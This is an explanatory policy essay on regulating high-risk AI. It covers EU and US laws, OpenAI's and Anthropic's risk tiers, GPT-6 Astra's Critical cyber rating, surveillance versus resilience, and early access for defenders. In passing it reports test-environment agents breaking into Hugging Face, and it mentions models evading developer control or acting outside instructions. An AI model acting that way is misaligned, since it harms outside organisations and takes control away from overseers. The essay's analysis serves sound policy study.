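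A legislature can reduce that incentive by requiring tests of every model above a compute threshold and making stricter duties depend on the results. The air-cargo programme works similarly, with a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one on whatever the first check flags. Both systems can miss a threat at the first check, since a small but dangerous model below the compute threshold would not have to be tested.

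### The EU's top tier for models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Models with "systemic risk" form a stricter tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the tier. The provider must then:

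- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks
- monitor and report serious incidents, and take corrective action
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not specify how safe a model has to be, but a Code of Practice completed in 2025 adds some detail. For the top tier, it requires companies to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide in advance how much risk they will accept, so they still make the first judgement about what is too dangerous.

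Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Just before these powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their precautions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

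An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The strict rules for the most powerful models are already in force.

The Omnibus also added a prohibition that suggests another way to draw the line. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that capability alone does not make a system illegal. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it.

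A similar test could apply to AI help with weapons. It would assess the model together with its safeguards, which is fairer to a careful developer than assessing the model's raw capability. Open-weight models would be the difficult case because users can remove the safeguards, and a court would have to decide whether doing so counted as a significant modification.

### American laws and the White House accord

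California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets developers' duties according to both the model and the firm. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later refinement. These developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

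A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a developer to stay under the limit by splitting itself up.

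SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain crimes or cyber attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, which makes it a legal version of the uplift test.

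New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord needs no threshold because it covers only the companies that signed it, so it places no duties on a company that refuses to sign.

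| Rule | Main duties | Who can check or penalise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain security | European Commission | Binding, with full powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
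| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Auditors | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | An outside auditor | Voluntary |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in every half hour or less. The state law therefore has to rely mainly on publicity and on a company's reluctance to have a court find that it broke its own safety promises.

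All these rules depend heavily on what developers choose to report. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. IAEA inspectors measure some of a state's nuclear material themselves before they accept its declaration. Thirty-six people could not check every large model this way, but they could check a sample and investigate after incidents.

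### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers trigger

The laws leave much to companies' own frameworks, so the tiers in those frameworks matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes.

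Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, the company must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. The extra duty makes sense because a model that can break into well-protected systems may be dangerous even without a release, if someone steals it or it acts outside its instructions.

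An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would fall below this threshold, although it would count as catastrophic in California.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. The safeguards for CB-1 include tighter security for the model's weights, as well as filters that block dangerous requests. CB-2 is meant to bring stronger protection because the attackers it covers are more skilled.

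Drawing the boundary between them requires judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. To dispute this, an outsider would need access to the model without safeguards and to weapons experts.

Companies can also change what a tier triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one, but these policies could weaken safeguards when competition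 is fiercest.

SB 53 makes such changes somewhat harder, though it still allows a large developer to adopt a weaker framework. The developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The company went through a milder version of the same process in June 2025, when, according to its first statement on Astra, it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

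On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It was already dealing with a July incident in which agents in its test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including work related to Astra, while it improved isolation and monitoring (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

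After further tests, the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. The restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

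The release began two days later. A limited set of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber functions.

OpenAI's most serious rating therefore set conditions on the release rather than stopping it. The conditions split the model into two products with very different numbers of users. In the misuse formula, N stayed small for the dangerous functions and became large for everything else. This works only while the safeguards hold and the weights stay secret. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have kept the dangerous functions restricted.

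The restriction also hinders defenders, because finding a flaw is as useful for repairing it as for exploiting it. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work. According to Riley in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, the company released GPT-6 Cyber in November, a version of Astra trained for authorised research and to test only the targets a researcher has permission to test.

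Timing is also a problem. The Critical tier requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI gathered the evidence that Astra belonged in that tier when much of its development was over. OpenAI had chosen its precautions for any work before August without that evidence. A developer can shorten this delay by applying the stricter tier as soon as it cannot rule out that a model belongs there, as OpenAI partly did in August. To eliminate the delay, the developer would have to predict a model's abilities before training.

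OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also decided that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by December.

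The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has now provided outside evidence about the rating. It ran GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both completed the exercise in every uninterrupted run, 11 for the older version and 12 for the newer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed it. Because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than the testers intended, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. It does support OpenAI's view that Astra was a large step up.

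The company applied its tier seriously in this case and accepted some burden in doing so. But the company itself set the threshold, ran the deciding tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. A regulator could leave the threshold, the tests and the choice of safeguards to the developer, which knows the model best, and still require an outsider to agree that the safeguards are sufficient.

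### Whether the EU Act is truly risk-based

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks much of the AI Act only resembles it. (CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported his research.) He mainly objects that legislators chose the risk categories through political bargaining, with little evidence about actual harm. The list of high-risk uses can cover a tool that finds duplicate records, unless its provider shows that it qualifies for an exemption. The Act also deals mainly with risks, although a proportionate rule would count the benefits people lose when regulation discourages a useful system.

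He also objects to the tier for general-purpose models. Risk depends on how people use a model as well as on its size, and smaller models can be just as risky as larger ones. He reports that France and Germany lobbied for a compute threshold that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He thinks the term "systemic risk" is so broad that providers cannot tell what they are supposed to reduce.

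Several of these criticisms are fair, and the Act allows some of the problems to be fixed. Ebers notes that the Commission can change the compute threshold and add other measures, such as capability tests. The Code of Practice has since made the concept of systemic risk more specific by naming the dangers companies must consider.

His demand for evidence is harder to meet when the danger is rare and extreme. Transport Canada could not estimate the baseline risk of a cargo bombing even with decades of aviation history. A legislature could get good statistics on AI-assisted mass attacks only after such attacks had happened. It can still ask for evidence about the steps leading to an attack, such as whether a model helps people complete difficult tasks.

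Ebers's principle that law should regulate applications rather than technology also fits poorly here. It works when the dangerous application has a lawful operator who can comply. When the likely operator is a criminal, rules may be able to affect only the developer of the underlying model.

### Whether regulators should sometimes refuse

Kaminski makes a more basic objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She argues that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology and then tries to fix its faults, when sometimes it might be better not to use the technology at all. Such regulation handles measurable harms best and can present a political choice as a technical one. For example, a compute threshold like 10^25 looks scientific even if governments negotiated it to protect particular companies. Kaminski also notes that risk regulation seldom compensates the people it fails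 to protect.

The EU's prohibitions are a partial reply, because they refuse some uses outright. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is less clearly one. The company says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which is close to the attitude Kaminski describes, of fixing the model and then releasing it.

Liability for damages could supplement the tiers by giving developers a reason to be careful about risks that no rule mentions. It is a weak remedy for the largest disasters, though, because a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage. The law has to act before harms of that size occur.

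Her main point still applies to the top tier. Neither the EU Act nor California's SB 53 names a capability that developers may not create. American policy on dangerous biology is stricter in this respect, since it forbids federal funding for some experiments no matter how careful the laboratory is. Supporters of the AI laws can reply that a dangerous capability is often very valuable too, as Astra's is for people who repair software. That is a good reason to restrict access to such a model instead of banning it, but it assumes that developers can control dangerous capabilities once they have created them.

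## If spread cannot be stopped: surveillance or stronger defences

Controls on developers, chips or DNA suppliers lose much of their value once a dangerous tool has reached many people. Writers who expect this have proposed two responses. Bostrom argues that, for the worst technologies, governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone was still preparing it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would leave the tool in wide use and build what they call resilience, the ability of likely targets to withstand an attack or recover from it.

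Under the misuse formula, either surveillance or stronger defences could in principle replace a limit on access. In the earlier example, ten million holders led to about ten expected misuses a year. Cutting the number of holders by 90%, arresting nine in ten attackers in time, or defeating nine in ten attempts would each reduce that to about one. The choice therefore depends on what each measure costs, how long it lasts and whether it is achievable.

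### Why a Type-1 technology would call for policing everyone

Bostrom calls the present world order, with its limited policing, weak global coordination and varied motives, the "semi-anarchic default condition". By his standard, a state has adequate policing only if it is virtually impossible for any individual or small group to carry out an illegal act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No state meets this standard, since murders still happen even in well-governed countries.

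He considers four ways to make the world safe from a Type-1 technology. Stopping technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would achieve little, because one remaining attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. He estimates that halving the number of people no threat can deter would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

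That figure is low because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. A single attacker could devastate civilization if one person could kill everybody, but it would take many if each could kill a million people. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of actual attackers reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude, halving prevents devastation in about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of cases.

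The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance, and a Type-1 technology could require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares a country that refused such policing on privacy grounds, even if it was otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### The High-tech Panopticon

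To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches and listens, and can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

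Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks falling hardware costs may soon make that price possible, but he does not claim that it is possible today. He also thinks the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

The tags would also reveal what someone asks an open-weight model on a home computer, which AI regulators cannot learn by supervising companies. Encryption would not hide these exchanges, because the authorities would see everything people typed and everything on their screens. Any less intrusive system would probably miss some private use of downloaded models.

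Even this system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom estimates that no threat could deter about 8,000 people. If each of them makes one attempt and the police stop 99.99% of the attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Civilization could survive an occasional miss if each attack destroyed one city, but not if each released a pathogen that killed billions.

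### Abuse, false alarms and an unproven premise

A government could turn such a system against its own people, and Bostrom concedes much of this objection. Universal surveillance could help a despot crush a rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual beliefs, and make everyone more cautious and conventional. A world government could also be a single point of failure if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it. Building the surveillance system and leaving it switched off would not remove the danger. Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez that surveillance equipment installed in homes could prove too powerful a tool in the wrong hands, even after years of scrupulous use. Bostrom accepts that a society that builds a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" takes a risk whatever its intentions.

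His main answer is better design. Several independent parties might have to consent before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. These safeguards would help, but requiring consent conflicts with his warning that the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use could be hours or days. Getting consent from several parties may take too long, and a system that can act without it is easier to abuse.

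False alarms would be a problem even under an honest government. Bostrom describes, without recommending it, a policy of jailing people whenever unreliable indicators suggest a more than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

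Even that ratio would require a very accurate test. If the test caught every plotter and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other people, it would produce those 800,000 prisoners. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would produce 80 million, or 10,000 for each plotter. The Panopticon reduces this harm by starting with a question, as the air-cargo programme does, and reserving arrest for people who refuse to stop. But a question about a parcel takes an airline employee a few minutes, whereas each flag in the Panopticon means an official watches somebody at home.

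Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists. He says the argument for surveillance is only as strong as the probability that it does, and he offers no overall judgement on whether to build the system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate probabilities of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they point out that forecasters have no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate catastrophic AI risk, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

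Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI policy generally, but their objection applies at least as strongly to universal surveillance. Bostrom could reply that nobody has grounds for confidence in the opposite view either, and that a government that waits for proof will have no time to build anything. That is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show how much liberty to give up for a danger of unknown probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if its main assumption is wrong. Backup power for hospitals easily passes that test, but making everyone wear a camera around their neck does not.

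### Bostrom's narrower measures

Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial solutions, and for biology they are much more modest than the Panopticon:

- Laboratories could run background checks on staff doing certain kinds of work, and monitor them.
- Governments could license amateur biologists and track important materials and equipment.
- A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine.
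- Funding bodies could ask whether a project's results would make bioterrorism easier, as well as whether the work is safe for the people doing it.
- Public money could favour protective work such as outbreak monitoring and better air filters.

American rules already include versions of several of these measures. Bostrom warns that they cover only some dangers and may work only for a time. Background checks are most useful in the first years after a discovery, when only people with special equipment can use it.

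Bostrom's preference for protective work is part of what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Protection should arrive first, or at least soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar, but they and Bostrom differ over how often defences can succeed. Bostrom thinks some weapons may keep their advantage over defences however advanced technology becomes. If so, there would be no adequate defence to invest in, and surveillance would be the fallback.

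### The case against keeping AI in few hands

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

1. A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who sends fraudulent emails may ask it to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive message, which are also ordinary marketing tasks. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the results. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to honest customers, and one that accepts them also serves the attacker.
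2. Limits on access will weaken. Many organisations publish their methods, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly severe measures to achieve the same effect.
3. Concentration creates weak points. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, much as computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on secrecy would also be badly prepared for a theft of the weights.
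4. Defenders lose useful tools. A model that refuses to look for security flaws cannot help a software company repair them, while a determined attacker can train another model that will.
5. The main defences should therefore be at the point of attack. Against fraudulent emails, these are mail filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. Against biological weapons, they include controls on materials and screening of DNA orders.

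The first step is convincing for tasks that look the same whether or not the user intends harm. It is weaker for requests that few honest people make, such as detailed help with growing a listed pathogen, because refusing them blocks little legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards in models can obstruct casual attackers.

The second step also shows only that each restriction is temporary. A leak ends a developer's control over the leaked model, but the developer can still restrict the next one, which may be the first with a particular dangerous capability. The important question is therefore how long a restriction lasts, and answering it requires evidence about how quickly other developers catch up.

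In biology, the fifth step relies on something very like nonproliferation, because a rule that stops people buying dangerous DNA limits who can obtain a weapon. Bostrom recommends such a rule too. The two sides' actual disagreement is about which item to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restrict physical materials, which have fewer uses than a general AI model and cannot be copied over the internet.

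They acknowledge that their argument leaves out military AI and assumes that AI will remain a tool under human control. They also say that some of their proposals, including open model releases and wide availability of AI for defence, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. Most of their other proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, do not involve that trade-off.

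### What society can do after a model has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the resilience argument more systematically in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They treat adaptation as a complement to restriction. Restriction changes which AI capabilities exist and who has them, while adaptation takes both as fixed and tries to reduce the resulting harm. They compare combining the two to preparing for a warmer climate while cutting emissions.

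They argue that adaptation is needed partly because training is getting cheaper, which also weakens chip controls. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, a smaller company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. As costs fall, a rule aimed at that level of ability would eventually have to cover individual citizens.

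Their framework follows the path from a spread of capability to its final damage and places measures at three points. For an attack on a power grid or a hospital's network, they would look like this:

| Type of measure | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, better detection of intruders |
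| Defence | Stops the attack from succeeding, or limits its first effects | Finding and repairing flaws with AI, sharing warnings between organisations |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after the attack has succeeded | Backup power, practice at restarting the grid, compensation |

Remedies have an advantage in a bomb-in-a-box scenario because nobody has to recognise the attacker or the weapon. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whether a terrorist, a software error or a storm cut the power. A regulator can also grade targets more easily than tools, because hospitals and power stations have known addresses and are not disguised. It could put the sites whose failure would kill the most people in a top tier and require them to have stronger protection.

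It is much less certain how well these measures work against attacks that use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence on that question. Its examples of measures for cyber and biological attacks come from dangers that did not involve AI. The measures may well work against AI-assisted attacks too, since a defence can still stop an attacker who has better information, but a large increase in the number or skill of attackers could overwhelm a previously adequate defence.

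### Software: quick to repair, slow to update

Resilience is most feasible in software. A company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers, sometimes within days of learning about a flaw. Defenders also have access to the source code and can test their own systems as often as they like.

History gives this view some support. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Yet they became a standard defensive tool, largely because defenders paid for their development and knew their own systems better than attackers did. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions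 that Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled attempts to exploit a flaw in 2025.

The essay acknowledges that this history was painful at times. When computer worms first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a time, and teenagers could bring down major websites. The essay predicts another difficult period, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at particular risk.

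These organisations are vulnerable partly because a security update only protects the computers it is installed on. In March 2017, Microsoft released an update for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited two months later. WannaCry still spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. A hospital may have to test each update with its medical equipment before installing it, and some old machines no longer receive updates.

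The benefit of a repair that only some organisations have installed depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 95% of 10,000 hospitals install an update within a week. If an attacker can damage only hospitals without the update, the remaining 500 are still a serious problem, but the potential damage has fallen by 95%. If all 10,000 depend on a supplier that has not installed it, the potential damage may not have fallen at all. Publishing a repair can also make organisations that are slow to install it less safe, because attackers can compare the program's old and new versions to find the flaw.

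### Biology: slower defences and a moving target

Biological defences take much longer. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but Britain did not approve its first one until December 2020, almost eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome. Factories then had to produce billions of doses. Each dose needs ingredients, a vial and someone to give it, whereas a software company can copy a repair at no cost.

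Speed matters most if a disease spreads from person to person. If cases double every week, 100 infections become about two million in 100 days. People would avoid one another before then, which would slow the spread, but even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive after a great deal of harm. Anthrax is easier to contain because it hardly ever spreads between people, and a government can stockpile antibiotics for people exposed in an attack.

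Unlike a vaccine, cleaner indoor air works against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. But someone has to install and maintain filters or ventilation in each building, which would take years. Cleaner air would also do nothing against a disease that spreads mainly by touch or through food.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that attackers currently have an advantage over defenders in biosecurity, with AI possibly increasing it. One study is not conclusive, but the finding is consistent with attackers being able to move faster. AI may also help to develop treatments and detect outbreaks, but attackers need no approval, while these advances still have to go through trials, manufacturing and clinics.

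Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also faces physical obstacles, which society can strengthen. They argue that any obstacle to ordinary bioterrorism will also obstruct bioterrorism with AI help. This is mostly right for materials and equipment. It holds less well for DNA screening, since AI-designed sequences have evaded screening software in computer tests. The argument is strongest if AI adds little to what an attacker can already do, which experiments would need to test.

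### Early access for defenders

If a new model can find security flaws, its developer can give defenders access before potential attackers get it. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this because widely available models tend to lag behind the best ones, which gives defenders time to fix the flaws.

If a program has 100 serious flaws and a model can find 80 of them, releasing the model to everyone at once lets attackers look for all 80 while defenders are still working. If defenders get the model first and repair all 80, only 20 remain. An attacker who later uses the same model may find none of those, because the model has already missed them. A different model with the same success rate would find about 16. Early access therefore works best against attackers whose tools resemble the defenders'.

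OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a large attempt to do this. When it began in May 2026, its users included Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle, according to Quartz (2026). By then, OpenAI had extended a related scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified professionals and hundreds of teams. It reported that its Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 flaws rated critical or high.

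In June the company released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so much of the benefit to defenders may come from permission to make requests that the ordinary version refuses. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the results that OpenAI reported for web browsers:

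- Researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.
- They found more than ten in WebKit, the software on which Safari is built.
- Mozilla repaired a Firefox flaw, found with GPT-5.5, two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers break into popular products using flaws their makers do not know about. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew.

The Firefox case is the most informative because outsiders' behaviour supports it. The withdrawals suggest that several contestants had found the same flaw or built their attacks on it, although entrants can withdraw for other reasons. If their attacks did depend on it, defenders using AI had fixed a flaw that skilled people were ready to exploit.

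Later results are similar. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers used the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two high-severity flaws in Chrome, which Google fixed, and three critical ones in a popular database. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some especially risky requests, such as looking for weak points in live systems. OpenAI also says in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that trusted customers used the model to speed up their defensive work.

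Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the models. They usefully count flaws found and repaired, but do not show how many serious flaws remain or whether successful attacks have become rarer. Better measures would be the share of serious flaws that defenders repair before anyone exploits them and how long hospitals and local governments take to install the repairs.

OpenAI recognises the second problem. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*, it said that vulnerability reports alone "do not protect anyone". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, the company believes AI has made fixing flaws harder than finding them. The June expansion therefore concentrated on repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* explains that it included Patch the Planet, a project with the security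 firm Trail of Bits and others to help maintainers of open-source software.

By August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) was warning of a "growing defense gap", because most organisations could not respond as fast as AI was changing the threat. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers can apply. These are much closer than Cisco to the organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about. But a small hospital may need a technician and a replacement for an old machine more than it needs a better list of security flaws.

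Early access also depends on the kind of restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and a vetted employee can still misuse or leak the tool. If the developer published the weights on the first day, defenders would have no head start. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in their later essay, where they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They also call current schemes for defenders important but insufficient.

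### The time that defences need

Advocates of restriction can accept that every limit on access will eventually fail and still want limits, because strengthening society takes time. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures that fall behind quickly improving AI. They argue that protective measures depend on how much time passes between when a developer tells the government about a dangerous capability and when malicious people obtain it.

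They are concerned about AI that could rapidly improve itself, or other systems, until it could cause tens of millions of deaths. They recommend caution with such AI until someone has shown that society can withstand attacks on that scale. They acknowledge that spreading a capability can also strengthen defences and prevent a concentration of power, and they are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Their position therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict it.

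The value of a delay depends on the defence. Suppose a restriction gives six months' warning and everyone starts work at once. The times in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Defence | Time to put in place | Time exposed after six months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair that installs itself | 1 month | None |
| Software repair that a hospital has to test and schedule | 12 months | 6 months |
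| Better ventilation in a country's public buildings | 10 years | 9½ years |

Six months would be extremely useful to a browser maker but would make almost no difference to a national building programme. Developers of a new vaccine cannot start on the final product until they know the pathogen, so a warning that AI models have become more capable isn't enough for them to begin. The warning does give a government time to build factories, stockpile masks and improve outbreak monitoring. Work on the slowest defences therefore has to start long before any particular model causes alarm.

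Governments tend to neglect such early work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that resilience benefits so many people that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect society's systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation made a much larger pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial "in the coming months".

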